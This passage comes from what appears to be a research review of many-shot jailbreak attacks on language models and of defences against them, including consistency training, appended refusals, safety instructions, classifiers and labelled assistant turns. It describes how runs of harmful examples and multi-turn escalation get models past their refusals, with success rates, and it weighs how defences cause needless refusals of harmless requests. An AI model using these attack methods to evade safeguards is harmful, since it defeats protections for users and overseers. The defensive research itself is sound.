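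Reasoning seems to protect models most when they are already hard to mislead. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studies attacks in general, found this repeatedly and suggests that even light training on attacked inputs makes later reasoning more effective. If this holds for many-shot prompts, developers should add reasoning to safety training rather than replace it.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models, such as Qwen3, also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

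### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer with and without misleading text. They collect the model's answer to a plain question, then add the misleading text and train the model to give its original answer. Nobody has to write correct answers, because the training uses the model's original ones.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed this method on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. In their training data, the misleading text was a user's suggestion that a particular answer might be right. They then tested whether the model also resisted kinds of misleading text that it hadn't seen in training, including three that involve examples.

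- In one test, an example gave a wrong answer to the question that the model then had to answer.
- In another, a black square marked the correct option in every example but a wrong option in the final question.
- In the third, the model judged whether bets had been worth making. Every good bet in the examples had paid off and every bad one had lost, but the final bet turned out the other way.

The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the wrong answer when the examples pointed to it. For the control, the researchers gave the model a similar amount of training on its own answers, without any misleading text.

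| Misleading examples | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcomes of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |

Training against a user's suggestions therefore made the model less susceptible to patterns in examples, although none of the misleading training prompts relied on such a pattern. However, the control shows that more than half of the improvement with black squares came from further training of any kind. The prompts were also short, with factual questions, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

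Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later applied the method to refusals in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in other text. They then trained the model to refuse the wrapped versions too. On one set of harmful requests, this lowered the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, from 67.8% to 2.9%.

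The training also made Gemini answer noticeably fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two benchmarks of each kind, the trained model answered 5.7% of harmful requests and 75.5% of harmless ones. Training the model's internal activity to stay the same, instead of its answers, left it answering 88.3% of harmless requests but also 38.1% of harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary training against needless refusals would partly reverse the drop in harmless requests answered, but they didn't try it.

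The wrappers that Irpan and colleagues describe include role-play and added phrases but not runs of example answers, so these figures don't show how Gemini would respond to a many-shot prompt. A developer could easily adapt the method by recording how a model answers a request without examples, then training it to answer the same way after 100 harmful examples. But consistency training treats the added text as irrelevant, and people usually put examples in a prompt because they want the model to use them. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

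### What resistance costs

Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot attacks and ordinary in-context learning share mechanisms. If they do, training against one could weaken the other. They found that after enough targeted fine-tuning, adding examples of harmless answers no longer made harmless answers more likely. This doesn't show that the model had become worse at learning something new, because it had already learned to give such answers without any examples, and more examples could add little.

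Ackerman and Panickssery directly tested whether the fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Each example paired a row of 16 ones and zeros with a row of the words "even" and "odd", and the model had to work out the rule without instructions. The fine-tuned model did this as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original while still refusing the harmful ones, and its score on a standard test of conversation barely changed, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10.

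The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists than the original. When the judges compared the two models' replies in long, ordinary conversations, they preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix the change in style.

Meta likewise reports little or no effect on needless refusals and most measures of helpfulness, but it didn't measure needless refusals in the many-shot test. In its wider comparison of models on long prompts, the largest Llama 3 model was safer than one unnamed competitor but refused more harmless requests.

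These tests may have missed the ability most at risk, which is adopting someone's opinions or manner of answering. Resisting harmful examples means refusing to adopt their manner, whereas the tests involved learning a rule about ones and zeros, which is quite different. Ackerman and Panickssery also included number puzzles in the training data, so their test of new learning resembled something the model had practised.

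Ordinary post-training already seems to affect the two abilities differently. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models could still use examples to perform general tasks, but most did worse than their base versions when they had to use examples to adapt to particular views or preferences. Of the seven comparisons in which tuning helped, two involved predicting a person's taste in chatbot replies, which is close to what the tuning was for.

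*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) adds that this loss grows with training pressure. It also cites Goyal and colleagues, who found that as instruction tuning went on, models relied first more, then less, on information in the prompt that contradicted what they had memorised. Both findings suggest that more post-training can make a model less likely to follow its context, though neither concerns training against many-shot prompts.

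The loss may be avoidable, because a model can pick up a format from the examples and still refuse, as Llama 3.1 8B often did in Dai and Patel's tests. A developer could check for this hidden loss with harmless examples, by counting how many French answers the prompt must contain before the model answers in French. If the user hasn't asked for a particular language, that number shouldn't rise after the model is trained against harmful examples.

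## What can be done in the prompt and around the model, and how exposed are current systems?

A company that rents access to another company's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add text to the prompt, run separate software that checks requests and answers, and control who writes each part of the conversation. Model developers can use the same measures in addition to training.

### Refusal examples and written warnings

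Examples of refusing dangerous requests might strengthen a model's refusals, since examples of answering them can weaken those refusals. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested this by placing one or two refused requests before the user's message. This often worked well against attacks that didn't use harmful examples. One such attack added a computer-generated string of characters to each request, and two refusals lowered its success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2 7B. With the added examples, responses took at most 2% longer.

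Scores on two general benchmarks, GLUE and MT-Bench, changed little, and Wei and colleagues say that false alarms aren't a concern with this defence. But both benchmarks consist of ordinary language and conversation tasks. An overcautious model could still do well on them, because it would mainly refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

The defence was much weaker when the attack itself used examples. The table shows how often such attacks succeeded on Vicuna-7B.

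| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful example | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Like Wolf and colleagues, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a safe component and a harmful one. If the harmful component starts with a weight of *λ* and each example provides at least *Δ* of evidence, this many refusals are enough to bring the model within *ε* of the safe component's behaviour:

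(1/*Δ*) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − *λ*)) + ln(1/*ε*))

For harmful examples, *λ* replaces 1 − *λ* in the formula. With *Δ* = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.001, three refusals are enough, while an attacker needs ten harmful examples. The formula covers only prompts with one kind of example, so these counts don't show that refusals would be stronger in a mixed prompt. If a prompt contains both kinds and they carry equal evidence, each refusal should cancel one harmful example. This roughly matches the table, where interpolating between the tested numbers gives two refusals about the same benefit as removing one of five harmful examples, or four of ten.

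Anil and colleagues tried the same defence on Claude 2.0 with far longer attacks. They placed 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning was far more effective, reducing the success rate to 2%. It consisted of a paragraph before the prompt, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse, and a one-sentence reminder after the prompt.

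The refusals were badly outnumbered, which explains why they did so little. Averaged over the four kinds of request in the earlier table for Claude 2.0, success rose from about 46% after 128 examples to 59% after 205. On that slope, a drop of seven points is what you would expect from removing about 40 harmful examples, or two for every refusal. This is a rough estimate, since seven points is only about 18 of the 256 test questions. (The main text says that these questions were about deception, while the appendix says that they came from every category. The starting rate of 61% fits the appendix better, because Claude 2.0 answered 73% of the deceptive requests in the earlier table.)

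The warning may have worked better than the refusals because it told the model directly what to watch for, or because part of it came after the harmful examples. Anil and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, but Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving a single refusal example around a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. The refusal therefore did about as badly at the start as Anil and colleagues' refusals, and nearly as well at the end as their warning. Position probably accounts for most of the gap between the warning and the refusals, although the two studies used different models and harmful examples. Dai and Patel likewise found that harmless examples lowered compliance most when they came last.

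According to The Decoder, the defence behind Anil and colleagues' best result classifies and modifies the prompt. The paper's appendix describes only the two fixed pieces of text, with no classifier, so the model received the warning whether or not the prompt was an attack. Anil and colleagues left measuring the effect on harmless requests to future work. Reminding a model to refuse anything against its principles could easily make it refuse too much.

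### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues turned the best position into a defence called SafeEnd. It adds one fixed pair, a request to get around a security system and a short refusal, after the user's final request. The table shows success rates for many-shot attacks on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The last column gives the largest drop on any of seven tests of ordinary ability.

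| Model | HarmBench, undefended | With SafeEnd | AdvBench, undefended | With SafeEnd | Largest loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 0.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% | 0.7 points |

SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a response from Llama. On two sets of harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on one set and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on the other. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini, also refused more harmless requests, which is SafeEnd's main possible drawback.

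The gains on the open models are large, but the undefended rates are uncertain. According to the results table, these prompts contained 32 harmful examples. Elsewhere, the paper gives Llama's rate as 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen's as 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with more. If those figures are right, the table compares at least Qwen's defended rate with an undefended rate from longer prompts. SafeEnd would still have helped, since the defended rates stayed at or below about 4% with up to 256 examples.

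The test may also have favoured the defence. Every harmful question in the examples began with "How can I", and so does the question in SafeEnd's own pair, so the refusal may have fitted the pattern it had to break unusually well. SafeEnd also reduced the success rates of two attacks that escalate over several turns to 0.0% on all four models, from as high as 100% on GPT-4o. The models' answers are worth checking, because the automated judge, Llama Guard 3, scored them as safe or unsafe and would have counted a reply as safe if it addressed the appended question instead of the user's. Chen and colleagues call for more human evaluation and for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

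### Does the theory explain the result?

Chen and colleagues designed SafeEnd after measuring how harmful examples change a model's internal activity. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the internal activity of Llama and Qwen at the end of the request. They then plotted the recordings on the two axes along which a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts varied most. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved further toward the harmless side each time the number of examples increased, and with 16 examples it lay entirely on that side.

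This drift doesn't translate directly into behaviour. In Qwen, the request had crossed to the harmless side after 16 examples, yet the attack's success rate on HarmBench never exceeded 39.5%, even with many more. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with harmless examples, so any long run of questions and answers might cause some of the drift. They call the drift nearly linear, but finding the groups in the right order doesn't show that each example moves the request by the same amount.

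They argue that each harmful example acts like a small training step towards harmful answers, and the final refusal acts like a step back. This reasoning is circular, as described earlier, and applying it to the defence raises further problems.

The claimed equivalence is a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a step as proportional to its size and is accurate only for small steps. For example, 1 + 2*s* approximates (1 + *s*)² well when *s* is 0.01 (1.02, against a true value of 1.0201) but poorly when *s* is 1 (3, against a true value of 4). For one refusal to cancel as many as 256 harmful examples, its step would have to be far larger than theirs, and the approximation is least reliable for large steps.

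Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal has an unusually large effect because safety training teaches models to give much the same reply to many different dangerous requests. They didn't measure this, and one more refusal should cause only a small update in these models, which had already learned to refuse. A long run of harmful answers might make a refusal surprising again and so increase its effect, but that would also need to be measured.

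The formula also can't explain why position matters so much, because it adds the harmful and safe shifts regardless of order. Treating them as a sequence of updates could give the last one more weight, but the theory would then need to specify how quickly later text cancels earlier text.

The most basic problem is that attention heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so text that comes after the user's request can't change the model's representation of it. Chen and colleagues write that the appended refusal pulls this representation back towards the region where the model refuses, but the refusal can affect only the tokens that follow it, including the point where the answer begins. They never measured internal activity with the defence in place, so their evidence of drift shows a possible cause of the attack's success but not how SafeEnd counters it.

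A simpler explanation is that models give a lot of weight to the most recent example, as GPT-3 did when it repeated the last label it had seen. The defence makes that example a refusal. To test this explanation, researchers could put a harmless question and answer there instead. If that also stopped most attacks, interrupting the pattern would be enough. If only a refusal worked, they could compare the model's internal activity at the start of its answer with and without the refusal.

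### Examples combined with a safety instruction

Many operators already have a safety instruction in the system prompt, and might add a few examples to support it. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that this can backfire (*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, 2026). They compared an instruction that gave the model a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") with one that gave it a task (to give safe responses and refuse harmful requests). They then added three examples, either ordinary questions with answers or dangerous requests with refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench requests in six kinds of attack, such as role-play.

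| Model | Role alone | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task alone | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

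Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a role instruction and weaken a task instruction. The second claim has better support. Across all five models, the task instruction lost an average of 6.6 points with ordinary examples and 8.7 with refusals.

For the role instruction, they report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points, but these exclude the reasoning model. The 2.0 figure also seems to exclude Llama, since the four non-reasoning models in the table average a gain of 1.4. With all five models included, ordinary examples made almost no difference and example refusals lowered safety by 0.9 points. Over the study's four sets of requests, both kinds of example lowered the average slightly. The losses for the task instruction were also smaller across these sets, at 3 to 4 points, and varied widely between models and sets.

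Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that examples compete with a task instruction for the model's attention but reinforce a role instruction. However, both instructions came before the examples and were about the same length, so if extra text takes attention from one, it should also take attention from the other. The model's understanding of a role might still make a difference, but Wang and colleagues didn't examine the models' attention.

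The written instruction accounted for most of the improvement. Without a defence, Qwen3 gave safe responses 75.6% of the time, and the role instruction alone raised that to 98.8%. Wang and colleagues tested small models and no many-shot prompts, so an operator shouldn't assume that either instruction would work against hundreds of harmful examples. The results are a good reason to test an instruction alone before adding refusals to it, particularly with a reasoning model.

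### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier is a separate program, often itself a language model, that labels text so that the service can block it. An input classifier checks the request, where dozens of dangerous questions with answers should be fairly easy to spot. Anil and colleagues note that a provider could watch for the repeated dialogue. An output classifier checks the answer, and it can work without identifying why the model wrote it, because dangerous instructions have the same content whether they follow 200 examples or none.

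Some answers look harmless until you know the question, so a classifier that checks answers may need to see both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system with "exchange classifiers", which judge outputs in the context of the conversation. The system aims to resist jailbreaks while keeping false alarms and computation low enough for commercial use. To save computation, it sends only flagged content to its more compute-intensive classifier. It also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity.

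Suppose a quick check uses 1 unit of compute, a thorough one uses 20, and the quick one flags 5% of conversations. Running the thorough check only on flagged conversations uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per conversation, a tenth of the compute needed to check everything thoroughly. If the thorough check wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless conversations it receives, the service blocks about 0.1% of harmless conversations overall. However, the thorough check never receives the harmful content that the quick one misses. If the quick check catches 95% of harmful content and the thorough one catches 98% of what it receives, together they catch about 93%.

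Long runs of examples could be a particular problem for a probe trained on short prompts. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the same harmful request looked increasingly like a harmless one as examples were added. A probe that relied on the same features could miss it, so developers should include many-shot prompts when they train and test probes. An exchange classifier also has to process the examples, so it could in principle be primed by them. A classifier given only the last question and the answer avoids this but has less context.

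Classifiers cover the subjects that their developers choose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of a system whose first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology. That classifier could pass a dangerous biology question on for closer inspection, but it would not flag insults from a model that had learned to insult people from the examples in its prompt.

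A much simpler check is enough for many stated instructions. An operator who requires English can run language-detection software on each answer and ask the model to try again if the answer is in French. Software can also check for a fixed word or a file format. These checks stop most errors caused by the examples from reaching the user, but they don't make the model less susceptible to the examples.

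How well a classifier seems to work depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes a grading guide based on whether an answer covers enough of the topics that a full answer would contain, with relevant technical detail and concrete steps. Dai and Patel counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. The same answers could therefore give a much lower success rate under the guide.

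### Who may write the assistant's turns

In 2024, according to Anil and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert a made-up conversation history, but the interfaces for developers did. Developers have good reasons to supply assistant turns, such as demonstrating a format or continuing a conversation that began with another model. A complete ban on supplied turns would prevent these uses and might achieve little, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations inside a single user message affected Gemini much more than supplied assistant turns did.

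A service can also remove role markers from the user's text before the model receives it. Ackerman and Panickssery combined this with their fine-tuning because they hypothesized that the markers make the pattern more noticeable. Removing them is sensible anyway, because a user's text shouldn't be able to pass for the conversation's real structure. But it can't be the only defence, because Anil and colleagues found that harmful answers became more likely at about the same rate when the examples used other labels. With enough examples, the model's internal representations of those labels came to resemble its representations of the standard ones.

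A provider could keep supplied turns but label them. When the model replies, the service could compute a short code from the text and a secret key, and the developer's program would send the code back with the conversation. The service could mark any assistant turn without a valid code as supplied. This goes further than Anthropic's check on edited history, but it would work only if the model used the label. Camassa and Shiller's warning about ready-made answers helped some models a lot and others hardly at all, so models would probably need training to use such labels.

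Applications that retrieve documents or web pages need a similar distinction. A retrieved page may contain a long list of questions and answers that nobody chose as demonstrations. The application can keep the operator's own examples in the system prompt, return retrieved text as tool output, and tell the model that this text is material to consult, not a pattern to follow. A system message of this kind eliminated the misaligned answers in Liu and colleagues' tests. Without such a message, returning the text as tool output isn't enough for at least some models, since Gemini continued bad advice from tool output when the user asked it to.

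### How exposed are current systems?

Commercial models from 2024 and 2025 seem to resist plain many-shot prompts better than Claude 2.0 did. In a replication on HarmBench, Anil and colleagues' attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 31% of the time with 128 examples. Chen and colleagues found success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmark. With 256 examples, the success rate was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

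These figures measure progress only roughly, because the two teams used different examples and judges. The newer prompts, from Chen and colleagues, were also much shorter. They averaged about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, compared with nearly 70,000 for Anil and colleagues' longest prompts, and left most of a modern context window empty. Not all recent models are resistant, either. In Dai and Patel's 2026 tests, Gemma-4-31B complied with more than half of harmful requests after harmful examples.

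There is less evidence about the newest commercial models. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in a small screening test, but the questions were harmless, so we can infer little about whether either model would answer a dangerous request after hundreds of examples. None of the many-shot experiments described so far included Claude Opus 5.

To judge a model's exposure to pattern priming, a reader would need success rates for stated numbers of examples. Developers' general statements about safety don't provide these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, says that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is mainly about what the model tends to do of its own accord, and a model with no bad tendencies could still be easy to prime. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lists tests of the model's safeguards,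 including new and more difficult ones, but a model that does well on harder requests may still fail on longer runs of examples. Where a developer gives no success rates for priming, the exposure is unknown, and there is no reason to assume that it's low.

Outside testers have published more about multi-turn attacks. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI applications, raised its attack success rate on GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios, and that OpenAI's system card has no equivalent figures. Cisco tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others, and found none completely safe from multi-turn manipulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Grok became much more vulnerable with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning also made Qwen3 less safe in Wang and colleagues' tests, although it helped models follow stated instructions in Camassa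 and Shiller's tests.

Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses. More importantly, these attacks used methods such as personas and rewording after a refusal, and the model wrote its own replies. They show that a low attack success rate on single requests is a poor guide to longer conversations. But a model could fail these tests and still resist a long run of supplied examples, or the reverse. In Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, for example, many-shot prompts succeeded about 10% of the time, while gradual escalation succeeded on every AdvBench request.

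Anthropic said in 2024 that it was publishing the many-shot results because others would probably discover the attack soon, and because the models of the time were not yet capable enough to pose truly catastrophic risks, which left time to develop defences. Models have become much more capable since, so current measurements matter more. A developer could provide them by testing a fixed set of requests with anything from no examples to as many as the context window holds, and publishing the attack's success rates for the model alone and with the service's classifiers running.
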